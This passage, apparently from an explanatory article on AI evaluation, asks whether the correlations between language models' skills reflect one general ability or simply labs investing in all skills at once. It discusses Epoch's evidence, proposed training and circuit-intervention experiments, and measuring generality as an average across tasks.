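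The contingent explanation can account for correlations as high as those researchers have found. Suppose ten skills have nothing to do with each other, but labs that spend heavily on one also spend heavily on the rest. If spending accounts for three quarters of the differences between models on each skill, any two skills will correlate at 0.75. One factor will account for 75 per cent of the variance, the same as in the study of 156 models. Shared training data could have a similar effect, since most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text.

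Epoch takes its second dimension as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic worked hard on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch thinks developers' spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since they would need less of this data if every improvement carried over to everything else. However, developers might buy such data even if it improved other abilities too.

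One test would be to check whether models' general scores still predict their scores on a benchmark for an unusual task that no developer had trained for. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make the well-known benchmarks a biased sample.

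An experiment would be more convincing than further correlations. Researchers could give several copies of one model extra training, each on a different skill, such as chess, translation or geometry. The copy trained on chess should also improve at translation if a single ability lies behind all the skills, but only at chess and closely related tasks if the skills are separate. The copies would have the same size and earlier training, so neither could explain the result. Kearns suggests intervening on the circuits linked to particular capabilities. Disabling a part that every task depends on should lower all the scores, while disabling a specialised part should lower only a few.

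Some researchers think evaluators don't need to answer this question. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality as average performance over a range of tasks, without assuming an inner property called intelligence. They note that the models that do well on the ARC-AGI puzzles are not always the ones people prefer on LMArena, a site where users compare answers. The average depends on which tasks are chosen, but evaluators can use it without making any claim about causes.

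For tasks similar to those in the average, that may be enough. A company that wants help with ordinary programming can rely on a model's record at programming, whether or not the same ability makes the model good at law. The cause matters more for a task unlike anything the model has trained on. A high general score is a good reason to expect success at such a task in the deep world, but in the contingent world the model may do badly until its developer trains it for that task too.
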